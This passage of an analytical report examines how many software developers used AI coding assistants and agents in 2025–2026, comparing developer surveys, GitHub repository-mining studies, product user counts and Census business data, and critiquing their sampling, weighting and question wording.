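JetBrains found that 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool at work in January 2026. In its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professionals between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. The second 90% covers a newer and more demanding kind of tool and counts only people who used it at least weekly.

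JetBrains gave no overall figure for agent use in January. The closest figure is the 74% who had adopted tools made specifically for developers, a category that included assistants and code editors as well as agents. Some of them presumably used only completions or chat, so the share using agents was probably lower than 74%.

The question's new wording could account for the whole difference between 74% and 90%. In January, 16% of developers used AI at work without having adopted a specialised tool, many of them presumably through chatbots such as ChatGPT. If all of them had come to think of their chatbot as an agent by the summer, the new question would have produced 90% without anyone switching tools.

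But other figures from the same two surveys suggest that much of the rise was real. Both times, JetBrains published usage shares for six specialised products, which added up to 85% in January and 103% by mid-year (the total can pass 100% because some people use several). If the average user used as many of these products as before, the same proportional growth would raise the 74% to about 90%.

But developers can use a product that contains an agent without handing it a whole task. GitHub Copilot, for example, offers completions, chat and agents under one name. JetBrains counts agents "in one form or another", whether they run on the developer's machine or in a data centre, so a developer who mainly accepts completions may have answered yes. Stack Overflow used a stricter definition in its 2025 survey, describing agents as "autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal to no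 direct human intervention". It also offered a separate answer for people who used AI only for completions or as a copilot, and 13.8% chose it.

Stack Overflow's lower figures for 2026 fit this explanation. In its April pulse, 40% of developers used agents daily, compared with 68% in JetBrains' survey a month or more later. The 40% excludes students and academics, so they don't explain the gap. Stack Overflow's main survey ran for seven weeks from 23 June, overlapping with JetBrains' fieldwork. In it, 66% of AI users used coding agents, so the share among all respondents was at least 24 points below JetBrains' 90%, although the respondents included people who don't program for a living. Both companies' figures show that agents spread very quickly in the first half of 2026, but JetBrains' 90% is better read as the share of developers who use a product with an agent in it than as the share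 who delegate whole tasks every week.

JetBrains published its annual report on 27 November. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short AI-generated item on the Chinese news site, reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work, based on 28,945 valid responses. The 96% almost certainly comes from the May to July fieldwork, because the item's usage shares for the two leading tools are identical to those from that period. It is the closest match to January's 90%, since both count any AI tool used at work, and suggests a rise of about six points in half a year. Part of that rise could come from the word "regularly", which appears in the January figure but not in DoNews' summary of the later one.

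### DORA's 90%

Salva (2025), of Google, reported a third figure of 90% in *How are developers using AI?*. This was the share of software development professionals who had adopted AI in DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 people, and he called it "a 14% increase from last year". The 2024 figure was 76% if he meant percentage points, or about 79% if he meant relative growth.

DORA asked respondents a yes-or-no question, "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?" (*Survey Questions*, 2025). The question doesn't mention code or how often people use the tools. Respondents' job titles could include back-end developer, product manager, designer and sales professional, and the tasks they could select for AI use included note taking and calendar management. A product manager who uses a chatbot to summarise meetings therefore counts the same as a developer who runs agents all day. DORA's figure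 is good evidence that AI use had become normal in software organisations by 2025, but it can't show whether a forecast of how many engineers use coding assistants was right.

It also doesn't cover 2026. DORA published a report in May of that year, but it was about the return companies get on their AI spending, according to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

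### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

People chose whether to take part in these surveys, which skews the results if AI users are more or less likely to respond than non-users. If 70,000 of 100,000 developers use AI, and 2% of the users but only 1% of the non-users respond, the survey gets answers from 1,400 users and 300 non-users, and its estimate of AI use is 82% instead of 70%. Inviting a million developers would produce ten times as many answers but the same 82%, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not of self-selection.

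Stack Overflow finds most of its survey respondents among its own visitors. Its *2024 Developer Survey* had 65,437 usable responses from 185 countries, but Stack Overflow acknowledges in the methodology notes that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitation. *Stack Overflow Survey*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, describes the survey's purpose as understanding the site's own users, a more modest aim than measuring all developers.

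Recruiting respondents through Stack Overflow could bias the measured adoption rate in either direction. Keen visitors to a programming site may also be keen to try new tools, which would make the rate too high. But AI now answers many of the questions that once brought people to the site, and 64% of respondents to the 2026 survey said they visited less for simple questions. The heaviest users of AI may therefore be the least likely to see the survey invitation. The number of respondents fell from 65,437 in 2024 to about 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. If those who left were mostly people who now ask a chatbot instead, Stack Overflow's adoption figures have become too low.

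The invitation can also affect who takes part. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) called AI the concern of the day and asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled, curious or wary, or sharpening pitchforks as a neo-Luddite". This wording is likely to attract people with strong opinions on both sides and put off some who find the subject dull. Stack Overflow also asked respondents to share the link widely, and warned that the survey software blocked Iran, Cuba and several other places and might not work for some people in China.

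A widely shared link can greatly change a survey's sample. *How Not to Survey Developers and Repositories* describes a study whose charts attracted attention on social media. So many respondents then came from one technology site, Slashdot, that the paper calls it the Slashdot survey.

JetBrains took more care over this in January. It recruited mainly through Instagram advertisements that described the survey as being about developers' tools in general, leaving out AI to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. It also kept its own name off the advertisements and the opening page, although it promoted the survey on its social media accounts too, and about 16% of the responses came from its research panel. The larger survey later in the year offered a chance to win a MacBook Pro, according to the French site Developpez.com's announcement, *JetBrains lance l'enquête 2026 sur l'écosystème des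 Développeurs* (2026). A prize can help by attracting people with no particular interest in the subject, but it also gives people a reason to rush through the survey or enter twice.

JetBrains removes suspicious responses after collecting them. For the previous year's survey, its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) describes 34 tests for identifying them, including checks for surveys completed too quickly and for contradictions, such as an 18-year-old reporting more than 16 years of professional experience.

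Quotas and weighting then correct the mix of respondents. Suppose half of all developers live in region A, where 80% use AI, and half in region B, where 50% do. The true rate is 65%. A survey gets 800 answers from A and only 200 from B. Because AI users are more likely to respond, 90% of respondents in A and 60% in B say they use it. The raw result is (720 + 120) ÷ 1,000 = 84%. Weighting the regions equally lowers it to 75%. A quota, which fixes the number of answers to collect from each region in advance, would also have given 75% with 500 people from each.

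The remaining ten points of error arise because, within each region, users were more likely to respond than non-users. Weighting by region can't remove this error, and weighting by AI use would require already knowing how many developers use AI, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

Quotas and weights also depend on the accuracy of the population figures behind them. JetBrains sets its quotas from its own estimates of how many developers each region has. In January it then weighted the responses by region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products, using targets from its own 2025 survey. It used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the target for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. If the 2025 survey had too many experienced developers, the weighted January results would too.

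The 2025 survey weighted its respondents in a more elaborate way. JetBrains used people who had come through outside channels, such as paid advertisements, as its baseline, because they were less likely to be its customers. It weighted them to match the developer population of 19 regions and fixed the share of students and unemployed people at 17%. It then added respondents from its own channels and solved more than 30 equations and inequalities to find weights that kept the mix of programming languages and JetBrains customers the same as in the baseline. Many sets of weights can satisfy such equations, so JetBrains chose the one that varied least from person to person, to keep any small group from counting too much.

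It still suspected that its customers had been more willing to finish the questionnaire, so it multiplied their share by 0.9. The correction is rough, but it hardly affects a figure for AI use. If customers made up 40% of the sample and 95% of them used AI, compared with 85% of everyone else, cutting their share to 36% would lower the overall rate from 89% to 88.6%.

Weighting survey responses cannot correct inaccurate answers. Some developers may not realise that an editor feature uses AI, and others may overstate their use because their employer expects them to use AI.

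### The range for 2026

SlashData, a research company that surveys developers, provides an outside check on the three organisations' results. SlashData (2026) found that 88% of professional developers worked with AI models, tools or services in some way in the first quarter of 2026, up from 76% a year earlier. Its narrower figure, for AI-assisted tools, was 79%. Both are close to JetBrains' January results of 90% for any tool and 74% for specialised ones, although the companies' definitions don't match exactly.

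| What counts as use | Survey | When in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI models, tools or services | SlashData | January to March | 88% |
| Any AI tool at work, regularly | JetBrains | January | 90% |
| Any AI tool at work | JetBrains, reported by DoNews | Probably May to July | 96% |
| Specialised developer tools | JetBrains | January | 74% |
| AI-assisted tools | SlashData | January to March | 79% |
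| AI tools, daily | Stack Overflow | February | 58% |
| Agents, at any frequency | Stack Overflow | April | 59% |
| Agents, at least weekly | JetBrains | May to July | 90% |
| Agents, daily | Stack Overflow | April | 37% |
| Agents, daily | JetBrains | May to July | 68% |

The surveys suggest that 88% to 96% of professional developers use some AI tool at work. The upper figure is less reliable because it comes from an automatically written summary, and self-selection could have raised all three figures. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as non-users, a reported 90% would mean a true rate of 82%, and the bottom of the range would fall from 88% to about 79%. If they were three times as likely, 90% would mean 75%. The true rate would be as low as 50% only if they were nine times as likely. "About nine in ten" is therefore a fair estimate for 2026, and a forecast that most developers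 would use AI by then is correct even after allowing for any plausible bias in who answered.

The range for agents is much wider. Stack Overflow's April figures imply that between 37% and 59% of its respondents used them at least weekly, while JetBrains' figure a few months later was 90%. A forecast that two-thirds of developers would use agents every week by mid-2026 would be wrong by Stack Overflow's figures but right by JetBrains'.

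## Checking the surveys against code repositories, product figures and official statistics

People chose whether to answer the developer surveys, and weighting can't fully correct for that. A survey figure is easier to trust if it fits evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires. Public code repositories contain some, because coding agents often leave traces in the projects they work on. Companies' user counts and a government survey of businesses provide further checks, but neither counts developers.

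### How *Agentic Much?* searched for agents

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents. In August 2025 they took a database of public projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), removed forks (copies of other projects), and kept those with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. A commit is a saved set of changes that records who made it. Only 130,621 of the hundreds of millions of projects on GitHub passed these filters. Some of those later disappeared or failed to load, and the researchers dropped about 500 more that held only personal settings. The result describes fairly serious open-source projects, and AI enthusiasts could not volunteer for the sample.

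The researchers then looked for traces of 63 agents. Some traces are files, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code. Others are lines in a commit that name an agent as author or co-author, branch names that begin with "copilot/", or labels such as "codex" on a pull request. They also read each project's .gitignore, which lists files to keep out of the repository. A project that lists CLAUDE.md there probably has a developer who uses Claude Code.

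By 21 February 2026, 12,861 projects contained an agent's file and another 2,606 mentioned one only in .gitignore. Of the 112,551 projects with neither, 12,951 had commits or pull requests that an agent had marked. These three groups total 28,418 projects, or 22.2% of all those examined.

The study's upper estimate is meant to include projects whose agents left no trace. Only 61% of the projects with file traces also had marked commits. If agents mark commits equally often in the other projects, the 12,951 projects with marked commits are 61% of a true total of about 21,220, and the overall share rises to 28.7%. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate fish populations from two catches, but it works only if the two samples are independent, and here they probably aren't. A developer who keeps agent files out of a repository may well turn off the agent's signature too, which would put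 the true share above 28.7%. Projects that added a file and then gave up on agents would lower it.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, a companion paper by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), put the share at 15% to 19% in October 2025. Both ends of the range therefore rose by about half in four months. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since the companion paper covered about three dozen agents.

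The later study's growth curve avoids this problem because the same rules apply to the whole period. It plots 26,883 projects by the date of their earliest trace, from January 2025 to 23 February 2026. The curve steepens at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several companies released agents. Growth slows from September to December but stays faster than before mid-May, then picks up sharply at the start of 2026. The researchers link this last increase to the stronger models released in late 2025. The dates fit, but the curve can't separate the effect of better models from that of publicity or lower prices. It also can't fall, because a project that stops using agents keeps its adoption date.

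### False positives and missed agents

Some apparent traces of AI use have nothing to do with AI. The makers of Aider, an early coding agent, suggest putting its instructions in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for advice to human contributors. Robbes and colleagues therefore didn't count files with that name, accepting that they would miss some Aider users.

To see how many false positives remained, two of the researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. Among those that still existed, they found eight commits, one pull request and no files that were clear false positives, along with 34 borderline cases. That is a very good result, but they drew every item from projects that had both file traces and marked commits, which are the easiest cases. The check therefore left out nearly half of the 28,418 adopters, which had only marked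 commits or pull requests and could be misclassified by a single false match.

Undetected agent use is probably the bigger problem. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn this off. Codex generally doesn't sign commits, and some developers let an agent edit the files but make the commit themselves. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) also found that among repositories whose agent instructions cover commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting the AI, about twice the share that require it.

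Projects that seem to have abandoned agents may still be using them. Robbes and colleagues looked at 500 projects where the share of marked commits had dropped to zero, and found that half had since added or edited a file of instructions or settings for an agent.

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They found 28,154 commits by late 2025 under Claude Code's own account, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages for its signature. The account search alone had found only 3.3% of the total. Codex, unlike Claude Code, left far more traces in pull requests than in commits, with 814,522 pull requests in another team's dataset but only 843 marked commits. Developers often squash a pull request into a single commit when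 they merge it, which can remove the agent's name. *Agentic Much?* searched both commits and pull requests, so it avoids the worst of this undercount.

### The counts from 2026

The 128,018 projects all existed by August 2025, so the study excludes newer ones. In April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 12,794 projects created since then in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*. Between 72% and 76% of them used agents, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects on the same date. Pooling the two groups gives roughly 31% to 37%. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, whose makers are not typical developers.

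Zarzycki's census covers 22,854 popular, active repositories on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder, rising to 59.6% among the 89 with the most stars. The 26.3% and the 26% in the April range for older projects measure different things, so their similarity does not show that adoption had stalled. Zarzycki counted only files, and only in one folder. In April, files visible in the repository had revealed 46% of the known adopters among older projects and 67% among newer ones. If the same held for Zarzycki's repositories, a full search would have found agents in between 39% and 57% of them. This estimate is rough because his projects are more popular than those in the April data.

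The highest figure for GitHub as a whole comes from its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). More than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that other pull requests also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. People may have opened more, or GitHub may have failed to recognise some of the agents' work.

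Counting pull requests is also very different from counting developers. Someone who runs five agents can open more pull requests overnight than a colleague opens in a month, and the team may reject most of them. Agents were much less common in software that many other programs depend on. AI World (2026) examined a million critical open-source repositories and found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May, up from 2% the previous October.

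| What the count covers | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established projects with agents | Robbes and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 15–19% |
| Established projects with agents | Robbes and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 22–29% |
| Established projects with agents | Robbes and colleagues | Apr 2026 | 26–33% |
| Projects created after August 2025 with agents | Robbes and colleagues | Apr 2026 | 72–76% |
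| Popular projects with an agent instruction file | Zarzycki | Oct 2026 | 26% |
| Pull requests to critical projects with an agent as co-author | AI World | May 2026 | 10% |
| All GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft | GitHub, reported by EconoTimes | Sep 2026 | Over 40% |

### How 17% of projects and 90% of developers can both be right

In autumn 2025, agents were visible in 15% to 19% of projects, while 90% of software professionals in DORA's survey said they used AI. An invented example shows how both could be true. Take 100 developers who each run one public project. Ninety use AI, but 59 of those use only completion or chat. The other 31 use agents, which matches the share in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Eleven of the 31 use them only on their employer's private code, and three more remove the traces of agent use from their projects. If all 100 answer a survey honestly,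 90% will say they use AI, but a researcher who searches their projects will find agents in 17.

The largest step in that example is the 59 people who use only completion or chat. Robbes and colleagues call it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether its author used such a tool, because an accepted suggestion looks like any other code. We can therefore use repository counts to check survey figures for agents, but not for AI tools in general.

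Agent use may be higher in private code than in public code, because employers often pay for agents, while many open-source volunteers have to buy their own. Robbes and colleagues found file traces of agents in 17% of the public repositories of 20 large organisations, compared with 12% of all projects. The share may be higher still in those organisations' private repositories, but outsiders can't search them.

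Project size has the opposite effect, because one developer using an agent is enough to mark a project. If each developer has a 5% chance of leaving a trace, a project with ten developers has a 40% chance of showing one. In the April count, Robbes and colleagues found file traces in 11% of the older projects with the fewest contributors and 22% of those with the most. A share of projects therefore can't be converted into a share of developers with a fixed multiplier.

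The trends are easier to compare than the levels. Agent use among Stack Overflow's respondents rose from 31% in its 2025 survey to 59% in April 2026. The share of established projects using agents rose from 15–19% in October to 26–33% in April. A change in who answered the survey could have inflated the first rise but not the second, so the repositories are good evidence that agents spread quickly. They give much weaker support to JetBrains' finding that 90% of developers used agents every week by mid-2026, since only about three-quarters of even the newest projects used them in April.

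### User counts need a denominator

GitHub had more than 180 million users by October 2025, including 36 million who had joined in the previous year, according to company figures reported in heise online's *GitHub*. *GitHub Statistics*, a page by the software vendor Panto, puts Copilot's users at "20M+" but doesn't specify whether they used it that month or had only tried it once.

Dividing Copilot's 20 million users by GitHub's 180 million gives an adoption rate of 11%, and dividing by the 26.9 million software engineers in the Stanford exercise gives 74%. Neither is a sound estimate. GitHub's total includes students, hobbyists and people who no longer use their accounts. The Stanford figure excludes most of these people, but they can still be among Copilot's 20 million, so the second calculation counts them as users but not as developers.

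The type of user count matters as much as the denominator. A count of registered users includes everyone who ever signed up, so it can keep growing even as people stop using the product. A count of monthly users is closer to the ladder's third rung, although one login a month is less than weekly use. A count of paying users excludes anyone on a free plan but can include unused licences. Suppose a product has 20 million registered users, eight million monthly users and three million paid seats. Its maker could truthfully publish any of these figures, and none would show how many users write software for a living.

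Adding up several products' users would count many people more than once, because they use more than one product. In *Agentic Much?*, about a third of the projects on the growth curve had traces of at least two agents.

GitHub did publish one adoption rate. Almost 80% of its new users used Copilot, heise online reported. The rate covers only people who had just joined GitHub, many of whom may be beginners, and leaves out professionals who joined earlier. It also implies about 29 million new Copilot users in one year, well above Panto's "20M+". Panto's figure may be out of date, or the two figures may be based on different definitions of a user.

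### The Census Bureau counts firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. The bureau picks the sample, so enthusiasts can't sign themselves up, but firms can decline to answer. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

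Those percentages count each firm once, whatever its size. A sample might contain one firm with 910 developers and nine firms with ten each. If everyone at the large firm uses AI and nobody at the small ones does, 10% of firms have adopted it but 91% of developers have. If instead each small firm has one user and the large firm has none, the figures are 90% of firms and under 1% of developers.

A firm can also answer yes without using AI for software. For example, a magazine publisher whose staff draft headlines with a chatbot might employ no developers. To get a figure comparable with the developer surveys, the Census Bureau would have to ask each firm how many developers it employs and how many of them use an assistant.

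## What developers use the tools for, and how far they trust them

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey found that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, but the share among all respondents was lower. According to SecurityLab's *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (2026), a Russian news report on the results, 83% of all respondents used some AI tool and 66% used coding assistants or agents, which would mean that 48% used a coding assistant or agent daily. However, Stack Overflow appears to give the 66% as a share of AI users only, which would put daily use at 40% of all respondents.

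Stack Overflow reported that a third of daily users spent four or more hours a day with AI. SecurityLab gives the exact figure as 30.9% of the 10,926 people who used AI of any kind every day. Another 24% spent two to four hours and 26% one to two, which leaves about 19% who spent less than an hour. Those who spent four or more hours were probably less than a quarter of the around 14,400 people who answered the survey's questions about attitudes and trust.

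Agents also make it harder for developers to report how many hours they use AI. A developer who starts an agent at nine, sits in meetings until noon and then reads its changes for half an hour could honestly answer either 30 minutes or three and a half hours. JetBrains' annual report measured dependence by tasks instead. More than half of agent users relied on AI for over 60% of their development tasks in the previous month, according to DoNews. A task can count whether the agent did all of it or only found the right file, so the figure doesn't show how much of their code AI wrote.

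### Plenty of familiar code, few live systems

Stack Overflow reported that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and 61% use it to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers are using. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a company that sells programming courses, adds that 58% use AI to write or improve tests and 50% to find their way around an unfamiliar code base. Its figures for generating code and debugging are two or three percentage points higher than Stack Overflow's, perhaps because they cover a slightly different group.

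Ardan Labs suggests that developers prefer AI for work with clear feedback. The usefulness ratings are consistent with this, as about 75% of respondents found AI useful or very useful for implementing software, against 35% for communication. Developers can run tests on code but not on an email to a client. If an assistant gets the online shop's delivery rule wrong, for example, the test for an order of exactly €50 can catch the error before release. On live systems, a mistake can do harm before anyone checks. If the assistant runs the wrong command on the shop's live order records, customers may be the first to notice.

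Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 76% of developers didn't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but this overstated the share, which was about 65%. Respondents chose one of five answers for each of 13 tasks. The 76% is based only on the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task, so it leaves out anyone who used or planned to use AI for all of them. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of people shows that about 19,200 of the 29,700 who answered for deployment didn't plan to use AI for it. By the same method, about 10% already used AI for deployment, 40% for debugging and 47% for writing code.

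All three shares look higher in 2026, but Stack Overflow changed the question that year, and the new percentages seem to cover only AI users. It had also changed the question in 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 82% used AI for writing code in 2024. A chart of the three results would show this use falling by almost half and then partly recovering, even though use of the tools grew quickly over those two years. The order of the tasks is more reliable than the trend, and deployment came far below writing code and debugging in both 2025 and 2026.

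A company's own logs can measure how much people use a tool for each task, and by that measure use is more uneven. Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition to Evidence*, studied 300 engineers at their employer, the Indian online pharmacy 1mg, which had built its own assistant. Work on user interfaces made up 25% of recorded use, fixing bugs 22%, generating server code 21%, and testing and automation 4%. This is compatible with 58% of developers writing tests with AI, because most of a team can use an assistant occasionally for tests and much more often for new code.

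### From Copilot to Claude Code

Developers changed products very quickly in 2026. JetBrains measured the share of professional developers worldwide who used each one at work.

| Product | Earlier share | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

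JetBrains sells competing tools, but its figures don't obviously favor its own assistants, which reached only 9%.

Copilot began with code completion, while Claude Code and Codex are agents, so the shift toward them suggests that more developers now hand pieces of work to AI. The best evidence is that 31% of developers named Claude Code as the AI coding tool they used most. They make up about four in five of its users, so most users weren't just trying it out.

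Copilot's decline is weaker evidence of a shift to agents, because Copilot offers them too. A developer who left it for Claude Code may already have been using Copilot's agent. Cursor, which also has agents, lost users as well, most sharply in China, where its share fell from 28% to 16%. Some of the movement was therefore from one agent to another. Publicity probably helped, as the share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% in January to 65% by the summer.

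The product shares also give a stricter count of agent users than JetBrains' headline figure of 90%. Between 39% and 55% of developers used Claude Code or Codex, depending on how many used both. Counting users of other agents would raise that range, and excluding people who use Claude Code only to ask questions would lower it.

Stack Overflow's product figures look much higher than JetBrains' because they appear to cover only people who use coding agents. Of those people, 66% used Claude Code and 59% used Copilot. Among all respondents, that is roughly 36% to 44% for Claude Code, in line with JetBrains, and 32% to 39% for Copilot, well above JetBrains' 21%. The surveys consistently show that Claude Code overtook Copilot, but how far Copilot fell is less certain.

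### Trust, and the jump that didn't happen

Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two percentages come from different questions. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026 it dropped the word "accuracy" and changed the answer options to describe when a person trusts the output.

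| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| **2025 (33,244 people)** | |
| Highly trust | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% |
| **2026 (14,304 people)** | |
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
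| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four answers for 2026. A developer who lets AI draft code but doesn't believe any of it until the tests pass might have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 her natural answer is that she trusts output she can easily verify, so she is counted in the 87% even though her view hasn't changed. The 31% is slightly off too, since the two trusting answers for 2025 add up to 33%.

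Stack Overflow described the 48% as trusting AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, but risk wasn't part of the answer they chose. Low-risk work was a separate answer, which 16.3% chose. Respondents could choose only one answer, even though several might have been true of them. Someone who trusts AI for many tasks but not important decisions may also check its output, so 48% is a minimum for the share who would trust what they can verify.

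In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that about 30% of developers trusted AI's output, down from about 40% a year before. But Stack Overflow had added a neutral answer in 2025, and some of the fall may have come from people with only mild trust choosing it.

The wording of a question about general attitudes changed less, so it gives a better idea of the trend. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026. The unfavourable share rose from 6% to 20% and then to 21.5%. If trust had really almost tripled in a year, the favourable share would probably have risen by far more than two points. People who already liked the tools warmed to them somewhat, with very favourable answers rising from 23% to 32%. But some people may have chosen that answer because the next one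 down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable".

Developers' worries about agents eased between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and its April 2026 pulse. The share strongly concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and the share strongly concerned about security fell from 56% to 44%. A different mix of respondents could explain part of this, but a modest gain in confidence is more plausible than a large one.

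What people allow an agent to do is probably a better measure of trust than what they say about it. In the same pulse survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. The other 37% may still check the work before releasing it, since a developer can leave an agent alone for an hour and then read every line it wrote.

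In 2025, developers also threw away much of what the tools produced. Once use of the assistant at 1mg had settled, engineers accepted 35% to 38% of the code it generated. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 people at one technology company, which found that many kept between a quarter and a half of the generated code. A rejected suggestion isn't always a sign of distrust, because the developer may have asked for three versions and kept one.

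### Following the same people

Annual surveys question different people each year, so they can't show whether individual developers changed their habits. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible people who answered in October, 95 took part again in April. Daily use was 57% in October and 61% in April, and the change among the 95 was no larger than chance could explain.

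That finding covers only existing users, because people had to be using an AI coding assistant to take part. The study couldn't record how newcomers went from no use to daily use, and it excluded anyone who gave up the tools. Few could have done so, since only four people who answered in April said they weren't using an assistant. The participants came largely through the researchers' professional networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, but their habits weren't unusual. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 60% of those who used AI used it daily.

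The 95 respondents changed which assistants they used much more than how often they used them. Between the two rounds, 82% changed their combination of assistants, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. So the rate of daily use can stay steady while what people do each day changes a lot. The second questionnaire came only two months after the first preview of Claude Code, so the study provides little evidence about habits with agents.

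Trust moved in both directions. One participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another described spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure or made up. Quality remained the most common main worry, though it fell from 44% of participants to 36%. The share whose main worry was maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later, rose from 3% to 19%. Vella and Blincoe found that maintainability was the only concern whose ranking changed by more than chance would explain. This worry takes time to develop because developers discover that code is hard to change only when they return to it.

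The 1mg study covers a tool's early months, when use rises faster. About 4% of the company's 300 engineers actively used its coding assistant in March 2025, the tool's first month. By the sixth month, 83% did. Kumar and colleagues then say use settled at around 60% "for the remainder of the study period", but the study ended in August 2025, which was the sixth month. They may have counted months from the launch of the company's automatic code reviewer the previous September, or the 60% may measure something else, so the figure isn't safe evidence that use fell after the peak.

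The climb from 4% to 83% also doesn't measure how quickly engineers discovered AI, because many had presumably tried ChatGPT or Copilot by then, and their employer was promoting a tool that its own staff had built. Use was also uneven. The 30 heaviest users put nearly 150,000 lines from the assistant into the company's software, while the 30 lightest put in about 200 lines between them.

After five months, 62% of the 228 engineers surveyed in July wanted to keep the code suggestions, 31% were undecided and 7% were opposed. More of them, 85%, were in favour of the automatic reviewer. The company blamed the doubts about the coding tool on unstable infrastructure, as the tool had at first taken two or three seconds to respond, which is slow for someone typing a line of code.

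### Who uses the tools less, and why

More experienced developers use AI somewhat less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 56% of developers with one to five years of work experience used it daily, compared with 47% of those with more than ten. People still learning to code used it less than either group, with 40% using it daily. TokyoDev's *AI usage* (2025), a survey by a job site for developers in Japan, found that those who never used AI to generate or rework code had a median of ten years' experience, compared with six for those who used it constantly.

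Distrust explains only a little of this. Among experienced developers, 21% highly distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 18% of early-career developers. The kind of work may matter more. When Stack Overflow asked how well AI handled complex tasks, 18% of the experienced group said they didn't use it for such tasks or didn't know, compared with 12% of the newer group. Senior developers don't always use AI less, though. Software architects were the most likely to use agents daily in the April pulse, but their published percentages are exactly what a group of 27 people would produce, so that result deserves little weight.

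The pulse also found that 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and 17% in energy. The 1,100 respondents were spread over 13 industries, an average of about 85 each, and chance can easily move the result for a group that small by ten points. The gap between financial technology and energy is probably real, but the industries in between may be in the wrong order.

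Employers' rules keep some developers from using the tools. In 2025, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's technology or security team had strict rules against using agents. Large organisations tend to have more such rules, which may help explain why small companies had adopted AI at a clearly higher rate in JetBrains' latest report, according to DoNews. The share of respondents who called cost a barrier to using agents fell from 53% in 2025 to 38% in April 2026.

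Developers who use AI less often also trust it less. In Stack Overflow's February pulse survey, 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Stack Overflow found it to be the main barrier for both groups. Practice may build confidence, or people who trusted the tools from the start may use them more, and one survey isn't enough to establish which.

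In 2025, 66% of respondents had run into AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", which can be worse than plainly wrong answers because they are harder to spot. By 2026, almost 59% gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies, according to SecurityLab. The most common reason, chosen by only 17%, was the fear of losing their skills or training their own replacement. If the same people answered the questions about using AI and avoiding it, at least 42% of them use AI and also have a reason to avoid it.

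## How the forecasts of developer numbers fared

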